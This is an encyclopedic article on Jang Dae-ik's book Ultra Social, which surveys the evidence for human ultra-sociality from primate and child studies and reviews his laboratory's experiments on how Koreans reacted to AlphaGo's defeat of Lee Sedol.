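# Jang Dae-ik's "Ultra Social" and whether AI can match human social intelligence

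## The book, its author and its reception in Korea

*Ultra Social* (울트라 소셜) is a 2017 book by Jang Dae-ik, a South Korean evolutionary scholar and philosopher of science who publishes in English as Dayk Jang. Jang argues that ultra-sociality (초사회성) sets *Homo sapiens* apart. The term refers to the human capacity to cooperate, learn and form bonds in large groups that include non-relatives, to a degree not seen in other primates.

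The book came out about a year after AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. If Jang is right, humans are unusual for their social abilities, not for skill at games like Go. To rival those abilities, a machine would have to work out what others want, learn from them and cooperate with them. Conversational AI systems have since made it possible for researchers to test whether machines can do this.

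### From engineering to evolution

Jang completed a first degree in mechanical engineering in 1994 at KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university. He then studied the history and philosophy of science at Seoul National University, finishing a doctorate in 2005. Between the two degrees, he was a visiting researcher at the London School of Economics' centre for the philosophy of science and at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. In 2006 he went for a year to the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University, where the philosopher Daniel Dennett was based.

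Seoul National University hired Jang in 2010. He was an associate professor in its College of Liberal Studies when *Ultra Social* appeared, and became a full professor there in 2019. In 2020 he took charge of a university centre for AI in education and started a company. He later moved to Gachon University. The publisher's text for the expanded edition of *Darwinian intelligence* (2012), a popular book by the biologist Choi Jae-cheon, lists Jang as a distinguished professor in Gachon's College of Entrepreneurship. It also credits him with the 2019 Korean translation of the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*.

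Jang has described his years between the humanities and science as uncomfortable. In the *Overview* of his Lab for Human Nature Studies & Philosophy of Biology, which serves as his research statement, he recalls that people in the humanities found him too science-oriented, while scientists wanted solid experimental results. His post at the College of Liberal Studies was the turning point, because the college let its professors study what they liked. He brought students of philosophy of biology, cognitive science and evolution into one laboratory, where they did both conceptual and experimental work.

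The statement divides that work into seven areas: conceptual issues in biology, morality, cultural evolution, sociality, evolutionary psychology, science and religion, and the social study of science and technology. Some of the work was public advocacy. When Korean creationists petitioned to change what school textbooks said about evolution, Jang persuaded fellow academics to write a rebuttal and spoke for the country's evolutionary scientists in *Nature* and *Science*. He also wrote about technology before AlphaGo. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists a 2013 conference paper on the ethics of brain-computer interfaces under the name *Dayk Jang*.

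### The Darwin trilogy

Before *Ultra Social*, Jang was known for three books with Darwin in the title: *Darwin's Table*, *Darwin's Study* and *Darwin's Garden*. *Ultra Social* builds on the first and the last.

Jang's *Darwin's Table* (2008) is popular science written as fiction. Leading evolutionists meet at the funeral of the Oxford biologist William Hamilton and agree to debate over dinner for a week, live on the BBC. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould lead opposing camps. On the second day they debate cooperation, asking whether selfish genes can explain Mother Teresa.

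The puzzle behind that question is also the one behind ultra-sociality. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, so a tendency to help others at a cost to oneself ought to die out. Hamilton's solution was to count the copies carried by relatives. In the simplest form of his rule, a gene for helping spreads when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the one helped (both counted in offspring) and *r* the relatedness between them. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For first cousins it is one eighth, and the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. For two strangers *r* is close to zero and hardly any benefit is large enough. The rule does well with ant colonies and families. It gives no direct account of why people queue, pay taxes or give blood, and a theory of human cooperation has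 to find something to add.

One candidate is selection between groups, in which groups of cooperators outlast groups of cheats even if cheats do better inside each group. The two camps in *Darwin's Table* disagree about this. Jang's main topic in the philosophy of biology is the "unit of selection" problem, the question of whether selection acts on genes, individuals or groups. According to his research statement, he has critically reviewed multi-level selection theory, the view that selection acts on several of these at once. He also heard the opposing case from the biologist Edward Wilson, whom he interviewed at Harvard in November 2013. Wilson had by then turned against Hamilton's theory of kin selection, and the interview ends the expanded edition of *Darwin's Table*.

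*Darwin's Garden*, the last book of the trilogy, contains Jang's own theory of what makes humans different. He starts from imitation. Over a long period, humans evolved an unusually sophisticated ability to copy one another, so they could hand down knowledge and skills as well as genes. Dawkins had coined the word "meme" for a piece of culture that spreads by copying, and Jang builds on the idea. In his account, humans are vehicles for both genes and memes, and to understand how they behave, one has to consider how successfully they spread both. He calls the extended version a general replicator theory (a replicator is anything that gets copied) and applies it to animals, humans and artificial objects.

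In one chapter in the first half of *Darwin's Garden*, Jang asks whether there is a boundary between human and nonhuman. He draws on actor-network theory, which counts things as well as people as participants in social life, and on Dennett's idea of an intentional system, meaning anything whose behaviour one can predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A chess program fits this definition. Jang was therefore using a concept that includes machines before he published a book on what sets humans apart.

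### Naturalizing sociality

*Ultra Social* grew out of a project that Jang calls the naturalization of sociality. In philosophy, to naturalize something is to explain it with the methods and findings of the natural sciences, rather than treat it as a matter for interpretation or a brute fact about human nature. The sciences Jang names are evolutionary biology, psychology and brain science. An evolutionary biologist can ask what advantage group life gave human ancestors, a psychologist what abilities people use when they deal with each other, and a brain scientist how the brain carries out those abilities.

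*Darwin's Garden* has a chapter on the project, titled "In what sense are humans social animals?" and subtitled "The naturalization of sociality". The publisher's summary of the book mentions the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that human groups naturally number about 150 and the hypothesis that the visible white of the human eye evolved to help people cooperate.

*Darwin's Garden* emphasizes imitation as the source of human sociality and culture, while *Ultra Social* emphasizes sociality itself as the distinguishing trait. The two positions are compatible if learning from others is part of ultra-sociality, as the definition above allows. But they suggest different tests for a machine. If imitation is the source, the test is whether the machine can copy what others know and pass it on. Language models have an obvious claim to at least the copying, because they are trained on an enormous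 amount of human writing. If sociality is the distinguishing trait, the machine would have to do more than copy, including cooperate and form bonds.

Jang gives *Ultra Social* a modest place in his own account of the project. His Lab for Human Nature Studies & Philosophy of Biology lists the book, a product of "interdisciplinary research on human sociality", as one of two achievements. The other is an experimental paper in *PLOS ONE* on how the density of people's social networks affects how they draw inferences. He then writes that a third item, the lab's experiments on how people responded to the AlphaGo match, is the most significant.

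### The word before Jang

The term "ultra-sociality" predates Jang's book. In 1983 the American psychologist Donald Campbell used it for the most social animal societies, those with a full-time division of labour, members who live on food gathered by others, and defenders who die for the group. Ants, termites and the people of early city-states all met his standard. Most workers in an insect colony are sterile and do not compete with each other to breed. City-dwellers do compete, and Campbell credited culture with restraining their selfishness.

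Peter Richerson, a biologist, and Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, developed the cultural half of this in the 1990s. Groups differ in their customs, and customs that help a group hold together spread when that group grows, conquers its neighbours or is imitated by others. Over many generations, they argued, living under such customs also led to genetic changes that favoured people inclined to follow norms and feel loyal to a tribe. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares young children with chimpanzees, took up the word in 2014, but he was interested in what individual humans can do that apes cannot. He argued that humans can form a joint goal with a partner and keep track of both roles in reaching it. He traced this ability to ancestors who had to find food together or go hungry.

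Turchin (2015), in *Ultrasociety*, brought the term to a general readership two years before Jang's book. Peter Turchin, who studies history with the tools of evolutionary science, wants to explain how people came to live in communities of hundreds of millions. Human societies overtook those of wasps, bees, termites and ants in scale only in the last 10,000 years, which he considers too fast for genetic evolution to account for. He attributes the change to cultural evolution driven by war. In his account, societies that cooperated well on a large scale defeated those that did not, and this pressure first produced despotic god-kings and later helped to remove them. David Sloan Wilson, a leading advocate of multi-level selection, praised the book for giving empirical detail to a thesis of Edward Wilson, whom Jang had gone to Harvard to interview.

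Turchin and Tomasello use "ultra-sociality" to mean different things. Turchin means a trait of whole societies, which is about 10,000 years old at the scale that interests him and invites comparison with insects. Tomasello means a trait of individual minds, which is far older and invites comparison with apes. Jang, with his background in primatology and psychology, is closer to Tomasello. The distinction matters for any comparison with AI because a researcher can test whether a program understands a false belief and score the result against a child's. There is no such test for having a tax system or an army, since these belong to societies and no individual human has them.

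Jang adopted the term, along with the idea that humans are an outlier that kinship alone cannot explain. Two things in his earlier work are more his own. First, he relies on imitation and memes where Turchin relies on conflict between groups, and since he has criticized multi-level selection, he would probably not accept Turchin's mechanism without changes. Second, he studied the subject in the laboratory, using the AlphaGo match as his material.

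### A year after AlphaGo

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The game remained difficult for computers long after chess, both because it has far too many possible positions to search them all and because strong players often describe choosing moves by feel. AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. The networks had learned from records of human games and from play against copies of the program.

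Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, played five games against AlphaGo in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won four games to one, losing only the fourth.

Korean scholars outside computer science were soon writing about the event. In *포스트휴먼은 어떻게 오는가* ("How does the posthuman come?"), Jeon Chihyung (전, 2017) examined how a posthuman being makes its entrance in a society, rather than whether such a being is technically possible. His cases were the Seoul match and the Cybathlon, a Zurich competition for people with disabilities who use advanced assistive devices. The article came out in August 2017, the same year as *Ultra Social*. Interest has lasted, and in *The future came first*, the writer Jang Gang-myeong (Jang, 2025), not to be confused with Jang Dae-ik, reported on what had happened to the Go world since Lee's defeat and predicted that many other industries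 would go through the same.

Much less is recorded about how readers received *Ultra Social*. A few searches in Korean turned up no review, interview, prize, later edition or academic citation, and no publisher's or library entry giving its subtitle and contents. This is too little evidence to tell whether the book succeeded or was neglected. The honours that booksellers list for Jang were for his earlier book *Darwin's Table*, which the newspaper *Hankyoreh* chose as a book of the year in 2008 and which won a national award for science writing in 2009.

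## How the argument for human ultra-sociality works

The argument for ultra-sociality starts from the claim that monkeys and apes living in larger groups need brains that can keep track of more companions. Humans also developed an ability to attend to things together, a theory of mind (the ability to work out what others want, intend or believe, even when the belief is false) and a habit of copying others faithfully. Each generation could then build on what the last one knew. This accumulated knowledge included customs and rules, which allowed people to cooperate with strangers.

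It is mostly unknown which studies Jang uses at each point. The research statement of Jang's Lab for Human Nature Studies & Philosophy of Biology mentions *Ultra Social* but none of the experiments in it. The standard evidence for the thesis comes from primatology and psychology, and most of it predates the book.

### Group size and the brain

Robin Dunbar's estimate of human group size comes from a comparison of primate brains. Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, used data on 36 primate genera, or sets of closely related species. For each genus he took the average group size and the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in group size. The line that best fitted the data was

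log₁₀(*N*) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(*C*)

where *N* is the average group size and *C* the neocortex ratio. The human neocortex takes up 1,006.5 of the brain's 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, which gives a ratio of 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613. Multiplying by 3.389 gives 2.077, adding 0.093 gives 2.170, and 10 to the power of 2.170 is about 148.

In Dunbar's equation, a 10% higher neocortex ratio predicts a 38% larger group. The human ratio is about 50% above the highest in any other primate, so the estimate for humans lies well outside the data. At that highest non-human ratio, the equation predicts a group of fewer than 40. Dunbar acknowledged this problem, describing the exercise as exploratory and giving a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 231.

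Dunbar then looked for groups of about 148 among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. Their societies had overnight camps of 30 to 50 people, villages or clans of 100 to 200, and tribes of 500 to 2,500. The villages or clans averaged 148.4 people in the nine societies with accurate counts. That is very close to 148, but the test was lenient because he asked only whether people formed any kind of group of the right size.

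The estimate also led Dunbar to a theory of language. Monkeys and apes maintain bonds by grooming each other, and they spend more time on it in larger groups. In a group of 148, grooming would take up more of the day than people could spare. Dunbar proposed that talking replaced grooming as a quicker way to bond and to learn how others behave. In his sample of conversations, people spent about 60% of the time on relationships and personal experiences.

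Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with more species and with methods that account for the resemblance between related species. Their Bayesian models put average human group size between 69 and 109, with 95% intervals spanning 4 to 520. Their least-squares models gave averages of 16 to 42, with intervals spanning 2 to 336. They concluded that nobody can derive a limit on human group size in this way.

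In *Dunbar's number*, an article for general readers, Dunbar replied that his critics had used the wrong kind of regression. Least squares assumes that brain sizes are measured exactly, and if they aren't, the fitted line is too shallow. He wrote that, on the same data, least squares predicts a group of 71 and his own method 158. He may well be right about the slope, but a choice of method that more than doubles the answer is a reason to distrust any single figure, and a better slope does not make the intervals narrow. Two of his critics answered in The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar's number* that nearly all the studies confirming the correlation had used the same dataset.

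Counting people's actual contacts has not settled the matter. The review *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists network sizes from 78 to 250, with an average of about 154, based on sources such as Christmas card lists and phone records. Other researchers have arrived at figures near 290, according to Live Science's *Are humans limited to 150 friends*.

A more basic objection is that group size may not have driven brain growth at all. Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham made this case in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). They compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies, and allowed for body size and ancestry. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while group size and mating system made no difference. DeCasien gave two possible reasons in *Investigating the evolutionary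 drivers of primate brain size*. Fruit may take more thought to find and eat because it is scattered, seasonal and often hard to get out of its skin. It also supplies more of the energy a large brain needs.

Dunbar's equation is about the neocortex, whereas the 2017 study was about the whole brain. DeCasien and Higham (2019) studied the neocortex specifically and found that diet quality predicted its relative size at least as well as social complexity did.

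Later work supports the social explanation more strongly. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, modelled how brains adapt as a lineage changes its diet or social system. Relative brain size increased in lineages that moved to more complex social systems and decreased in those that began eating leaves. Group size had a slight negative effect, which seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives. So there is decent evidence that social life affected primate brains, but little that group size was what mattered. DeCasien thinks the causes are harder to separate in humans, and suggests that toolmaking may have enlarged the brain first and social life made use of it afterwards.

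### Children and apes on the same tests

The thesis depends on humans having different social abilities from apes, but it doesn't need to explain why primate brains grew. Tomasello (2007) calls the human ability to pursue joint goals "shared intentionality". In his view, human thinking differs because people learn through others and collaborate, not because each person has more brainpower.

If he is right, young children should beat apes on social problems but not on physical ones. If humans are simply cleverer, children should do better on both. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The researchers chose children who could talk but were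 years away from school.

A human experimenter tested each participant alone, usually across a table and through a screen, for three to five hours spread over several days. In the physical tasks, participants had to follow a hidden reward as it moved, pick the larger of two amounts, or work out from a rattle which container was full. In the social tasks, they had to follow someone's gaze, use a pointing gesture to find a reward, or copy the solution to a puzzle. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

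| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social, overall** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were far better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%). On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species.

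Much of that gap comes from the social learning task, one of three rows averaged into the overall social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. The task had just three trials per participant. In one, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps* reported, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The toddlers copied the experimenter, while the apes tried to bite or break the tube. The theory-of-mind tasks were easy, covering gaze and intentions but not false beliefs.

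Herrmann and her colleagues themselves raised the possibility that humans specialise in reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. This would explain why the children also did better at some causal puzzles, such as the rattle.

The primatologist Frans de Waal immediately objected that the toddlers had the advantage of being tested by their own species, while the apes did not. He and three other researchers followed up with a letter to *Science*, *Comparing social skills of children and apes* (de Waal, Boesch and colleagues, 2008). Herrmann's team had already addressed this objection in the original paper. Earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no sign that it mattered whether a human or an ape took the other role, and the children had been shyer than the apes in the test situation.

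Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, extended the criticism to nine studies that compared apes with children, including Herrmann's. The apes in these studies sat behind bars or mesh. They were nearly always much older than the children, and few had grown up with people who constantly pointed at things. In one study, two apes had grown up in human surroundings, and they did about as well as the children at using a pointing gesture.

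That is a serious problem for the communication results but a smaller one for the copying results, because researchers have since tested the objections directly. Kalan and Tennie (2026) review these follow-up experiments in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*. Apes still did not copy actions when the demonstrator was a trained ape, and children still copied when researchers put them behind bars. Kalan and Tennie, one of whom works with wild apes and the other with captive ones, still consider it an open question whether apes copy spontaneously.

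Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave Herrmann's tasks to 18 macaques and baboons. Their results were largely comparable to those of the apes, even though monkeys have much smaller brains. Either the tests are too coarse to detect differences among primates, or brain size matters less for these skills than the first part of the argument implies.

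### Copying and the growth of knowledge

Apes have cultures too. In all the great apes, behaviour differs between populations in ways that genes and environment do not fully explain, and social learning is the most likely reason. Humans may be special in how exactly they copy. Tomasello (2018) recalls that his early experiments pointed to a clear contrast between chimpanzees, which emulated (aimed for the same result in their own way), and children, who imitated the actions themselves, but that he had to soften this contrast after later research.

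Children will copy even steps that serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten tested this in an experiment published in 2005, with young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary and children aged three and four. A demonstrator poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then used it to get a reward out through an opening at the front. The first step was useless because a barrier inside the box separated the hole from the reward. When the box was opaque, chimpanzees and children copied both steps. When it was transparent and the barrier was visible, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless step, but the children kept copying it.

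The children's habit of copying every step has an advantage, even though the chimpanzees look more sensible, because a learner often cannot tell which steps matter. Bitter cassava contains compounds that release cyanide, and people in the Amazon make it safe by grating, washing and resting it over several days. Someone who skipped a stage might feel fine for years while the poison built up. Children who copy the whole routine get the benefit without understanding the chemistry and can pass the routine on intact, so small improvements survive long enough for someone to add to them.

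Kalan and Tennie point out that researchers still dispute whether Horner and Whiten's experiment is a valid test of copying, since an ape might work out part of the solution without imitating anyone. Humans have also trained captive apes to imitate, so apes have at least some ability to do it. They may differ from children largely in how inclined they are to copy, since children copy constantly and without training.

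### Strangers, ants and bees

Cooperation with strangers needs an explanation beyond better copying. The usual one is that it depends on norms, markets, religions and laws, which are themselves products of accumulated culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested part of this in a 2010 study of 15 societies, from foragers to American wage-earners. In games where one player divides money with an anonymous partner, people from communities that bought more of their food made fairer offers. If kindness to strangers were a fixed human instinct, it should not vary with how much of their food people buy. The finding is a correlation, but it fits the idea that much of large-scale cooperation is learned.

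Ants and bees cooperate without most of this. Their colonies are families, and because males hatch from unfertilized eggs, full sisters have a relatedness of three quarters instead of the usual half. Under Hamilton's rule, this makes it easier for helping a sister to evolve. But kinship doesn't fully explain their cooperation. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters, and workers eat the eggs that other workers lay. Ants and bees also communicate differently from humans. Ants follow scent trails, and honeybees dance to indicate the direction and distance of food, using a largely inherited code.

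Like ants but unlike chimpanzees, humans can cooperate with group members they have never met. An ant will work beside an unfamiliar nestmate because the whole colony shares a smell. Chimpanzees need to know each other individually and often attack outsiders. Humans use accents, clothes and flags to identify group members, roughly as ants use scent, though a person can learn a new accent or change sides.

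In *The Ultrasocial Origin of Our Existential Crisis* (2021), the economist John Gowdy takes the resemblance further. He dates human ultra-sociality to the adoption of agriculture, when communities grew from a few dozen people to hundreds of thousands, with a very complex division of labour. Society then began to resemble a superorganism, the biologists' term for an insect colony that functions like one body. On this view, shared attention and faithful copying came long before ultra-sociality and were not enough to produce it. The disagreement is partly about what "ultra-social" means, but it also shows that the experiments on toddlers leave much of the growth from small bands to cities unexplained.

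### What ultra-sociality costs

People who learn by copying will also copy mistakes. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the actors about a third of the time, although the right answer was obvious.

People go along with a group partly because exclusion hurts. Psychologists study this with Cyberball, a computer game that Kipling Williams and colleagues introduced in 2000. A volunteer tosses a ball on screen with two other players, who seem to be real people but are controlled by the program. After a few throws, the other two stop passing to the volunteer. Nothing is at stake, yet people report feeling worse about themselves and less in control. In 2003, Naomi Eisenberger, Matthew Lieberman and Williams had 13 people play in a brain scanner. Exclusion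 raised activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that also responds to physical pain, and the volunteers with the largest increases reported the most distress.

Rejection and physical pain activate some of the same brain regions, but a finer analysis by Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues showed in 2014 that they produce different patterns of activity within those regions. The popular conclusion that the brain responds to both in the same way therefore goes too far. Rejection easily causes distress. In a 2004 experiment, people felt worse after exclusion even when researchers had told them that a computer controlled the other players.

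Jang's later book 공감의 반경 (*Radius of Empathy*, 2022) is about a third drawback, favouritism. Its background is research he began around the time of the 2018 inter-Korean summits, on how people might extend empathy to outsiders. The Korea Times' *Empathy in an era of division* describes a steady stream of bestsellers on empathy in South Korea. Jang thinks there is already too much of one kind of empathy, while most people who worry about division call for more.

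Jang distinguishes emotional empathy, which is feeling what another person feels, from cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's situation from their point of view without necessarily sharing the feeling. Emotional empathy comes most easily for people on one's own side, and the more strongly someone feels their hurts, the easier it becomes to hate whoever seems to have caused them. The first part of the book is titled "Empathy Creates Hate". Cognitive empathy can reach further, and Jang regards it as an attitude that schools and institutions can deliberately build. The "radius" in the book's title is how far it extends.

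The expanded edition of June 2025 adds parts on education and politics. According to the publisher's text in Librairie Coréenne's *Radius of empathy* listing, Jang felt that the divisions he described in 2022 had grown worse. The text presents the president's declaration of martial law on 3 December 2024 as an extreme case of favouring one's own group and hating the other.

In the education chapters, Jang returns to evolution. He cites the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who argues that early humans spread so successfully because grandmothers, siblings and neighbours helped to raise children. He contrasts this with Korean parents who put their own child above all others, and he fears these children never learn to see things from anyone else's point of view. In politics, he recommends that opposing groups meet regularly and work toward common goals. His example is Northern Ireland, where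 young Catholics and Protestants studied and volunteered together after the 1998 peace agreement.

His diagnosis has some independent support. Elizabeth Simas, Scott Clifford and Justin Kirkland found in 2020 that Americans who scored higher on empathic concern, a measure of compassion for people in trouble, were more hostile to the opposing party relative to their own. That evidence is American and mostly correlational, so it does not show that Korea's divisions have the same cause.

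Jang's remedy is harder to defend than his diagnosis, because cognitive empathy helps people understand what others want but doesn't give them a reason to care. A person can understand an opponent's point of view and use it to cheat or frighten them, as a confidence trickster does.

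## Jang on machines, and his experiments on the threat to human distinctiveness

Jang has written about AI mainly as something that people react to. His known remarks come from experiments his laboratory ran after the AlphaGo match, and they date from about 2020 or earlier. A few searches turned up no column, lecture or interview in which he discusses AI, and no passage about robots from *Ultra Social* or *Radius of Empathy*. These searches were too limited to establish whether he avoided the subject or whether ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed his mind.

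### Three claims about machines

The group used the AlphaGo match as the case for its 2017 *PLOS ONE* paper on social networks and inference, recording people's moods before and after it. Jang's fullest remarks about machines come at the end of *Combating Identity Threat of Machine* (Cha, Baek et al., 2019). He was the corresponding author and had seven co-authors, so the views are not his alone.

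The group asks whether people will stop needing each other's company once there are machines "more sociable than humans", and mentions the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. It also imagines that if machines outdid humans at everything, people would have no quality left to take pride in and might lose all motivation. The group therefore sees a case for regulating machines and the companies that make them, so that humans keep some advantage. A few lines later, it suggests that AI developers identify what humans still do better and build that next, for example emotional AI. Following this advice would remove the advantages that the regulation was meant to protect.

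Three claims about machines are easily confused. The first is that machines lack social cognition, the abilities people use to understand and learn from others. The second is that people will treat machines as social partners whether or not the machines have those abilities. The third is that machines threaten human distinctiveness, the belief that humans have valued qualities that nothing else has.

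Jang and his colleagues argue for the claim about distinctiveness, which is the only claim they test. They also ask whether machines might become social partners in the future. They do not say that machines must always lack social cognition, and their worry about very sociable machines would make little sense if they believed that.

In the research statement of his Lab for Human Nature Studies & Philosophy of Biology, Jang says he hopes to learn about "the social nature of group life" from the AlphaGo experiments. In these experiments, the machine plays the role of a rival group.

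### Losing a comparison

The idea of a rival group comes from social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979. People draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. If a comparison goes badly, they can leave the group, try to win next time or change what they are comparing. Nobody can leave the human species, and winning at Go soon became unrealistic, as an improved AlphaGo won all 60 of its online games against professionals.

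The remaining option is to change the comparison, which the theory calls social creativity. In 1992 Richard Lalonde described an ice hockey team that kept losing. The players admitted that their opponents were better, but considered them dirtier players.

Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, looked for the same response to machines. Their preliminary study found that Lee Sedol's defeat threatened people's idea of humans as rational and refined. The researchers called these qualities the threatened dimensions, and qualities the match had not affected, such as emotional responsiveness, the alternative dimensions.

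In Studies 1 to 3, the researchers reminded some participants of the comparison between humans and machines and compared them with a control group. In Study 1, those reminded were more likely to rate the alternative qualities as uniquely human. In Studies 2 and 3, they were more likely to rate humans as superior to machines in those qualities. In Study 4, a survey, people who felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in the threatened qualities put more value on the alternative ones as part of being human.

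The first three studies are good evidence that thinking about machines changes what people say about humans, because the researchers decided who got the reminder. Only Study 4 links the change to a sense of loss, and it was a survey, which is weaker evidence of cause. People who worry about machines may also prize emotion for other reasons. None of the four studies shows whether the participants were right, though humans probably were far ahead of machines in emotional responsiveness in the late 2010s.

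The qualities appear on two lists that the psychologist Nick Haslam drew up in 2006. Rationality and refinement are on his list of what separates humans from animals, and emotional responsiveness is on his list of what separates humans from machines. So the match weakened people's claim to a quality they had long used to set themselves above animals, and they turned to one that sets them apart from computers.

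### Whether the compensation helps

The 2019 paper tested whether this sort of compensation helps people. The researchers expected people who felt outclassed by machines at reasoning to reason worse, and they expected praise for some other human quality to prevent the decline.

They recruited 210 Korean undergraduates. Each read one of two newspaper-style articles about humans and machines competing at rational thinking. One version made the machines' lead look much more threatening. Each student then saw what looked like a survey of experts on human "cognitive openness", roughly the ability to think flexibly and creatively. In one version the experts rated humans highly, and the students wrote down why humans were superior. In the other, the experts were fairly negative. Finally, the students did 30 logic problems, believing that the researchers would compare their scores with those of an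 AI system being developed at their university. They had no time limit and could stop whenever they liked.

The average score was 24 out of 30. Among students who had not read the praise, each extra point of perceived threat on a six-point scale went with 0.47 fewer correct answers. Among those who had read it, perceived threat made no difference.

There are several reasons to doubt this result:

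- The threatening article had almost no effect on scores by itself (a correlation of −0.02). The effect appears only when the researchers sort students by how threatened they said they felt, which may reflect other differences between them.
- The comparison group read something unflattering about humans. The praise may have helped, or the criticism may have hurt.
- The paper gives average threat ratings of 4.59 and 3.03 for the two groups of readers, but 4.99 for everyone together. An overall average cannot be higher than both of its parts.
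- The researchers had data on the social networks of 81 students. Of these, 31 had not read the praise, and they scored about two points *higher* after the more threatening article.

Cha and colleagues suggest that threat may motivate people in close-knit groups. But in their figures the gap was larger among students with looser ties, although there were only ten of these students. The experiment is best read as a first attempt. The 2020 finding that people shift their values does not depend on it.

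### The AI Effect

Two psychologists at Stanford, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, reached a similar finding from the same starting point. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they had noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories soon turned to what AI could not yet do.

Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They thought humans share ten of them with AI, including using logic, using language, communicating and recognizing faces. They thought the other ten were distinctive of humans, including having culture, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

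About 800 other people then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Santoro and Monin named this the AI Effect, and found it again when they just told people that AI was improving.

They had also expected people to play down the shared attributes, but people did not. Those who had read about AI thought logic was as central to being human as before. This result fits the milder kind of social creativity, in which a group finds a new source of pride without giving up its old ones. It fits less well with the 2019 paper's prediction that people would lose interest in reasoning.

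The effect could also occur without anyone feeling threatened. People who have just read about AI, unlike those who have just read about trees, have machines in mind when a researcher asks what is essential to being human, so they naturally think of what machines lack. Study 4 of the 2020 paper is some evidence against this explanation, since it connects the change to a feeling of loss, but a survey can't rule it out.

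Aspects of ultra-sociality appear on both sides of the Stanford list. Relationships, culture and morality are on the human side, while language and communication, which people use to cooperate and teach each other, are among the shared attributes.

### Korean commentary after the match

Newspaper columns from the weeks after the match show the same response outside the laboratory. Three days after the last game, Lim (2016), in *Can AlphaGo cry?*, granted that AI "can do logic well" and asked about emotion, morality and relationships instead. Go has fixed rules and a finite board, so a machine can optimize its play, but Lim argues that human decisions depend on emotion. As evidence, Lim cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's observation that patients with damage to the brain's emotional centres can list the pros and cons of several restaurants but cannot choose one.

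The column's main example is a husband who picks a French restaurant because his wife is feeling nostalgic about a trip to Paris and he wants her to know that he loves her. He needs theory of mind to work out what she is feeling, and researchers can test for that in a machine. But a machine could make the right choice without wanting her to feel loved. Lim wrote only that AI could not do such things yet.

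The literary critic Kim Wook-dong (2016), in *AlphaGo's challenge and humanity's response*, did not allow for that possibility. Descartes and Pascal had found human dignity in thought, and Kim concluded from the match that thought might no longer belong to humans alone. He was willing to grant AI intuition, inference and even consciousness and will, but held that only humans can feel. He wanted young people to read more literature before their feelings dried up like a robot's.

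Jang bases part of his argument on the popular division between a logical left brain and an intuitive right brain. He writes that AI might replace the right side but never the left, though his description implies the reverse. Correcting the mix-up would not change his conclusion, which suggests that the conclusion did not depend on this part of the argument.

Five years later, Lee Jeong-hye took the opposite view in *For humans and AI to be compatible* (2021). Lee was an industrial engineer at UNIST, the South Korean university where Kim had been a visiting professor. Lee writes that audiences at public talks on AI always asked whether creativity and empathy were for humans alone, even if machines could see, hear and play Go. Lee thought the question came from parents worried about their children's future, and had to tell them that AI would soon compete with people in both. Machines could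 learn to imitate creative work from examples, as AlphaGo had learned Go.

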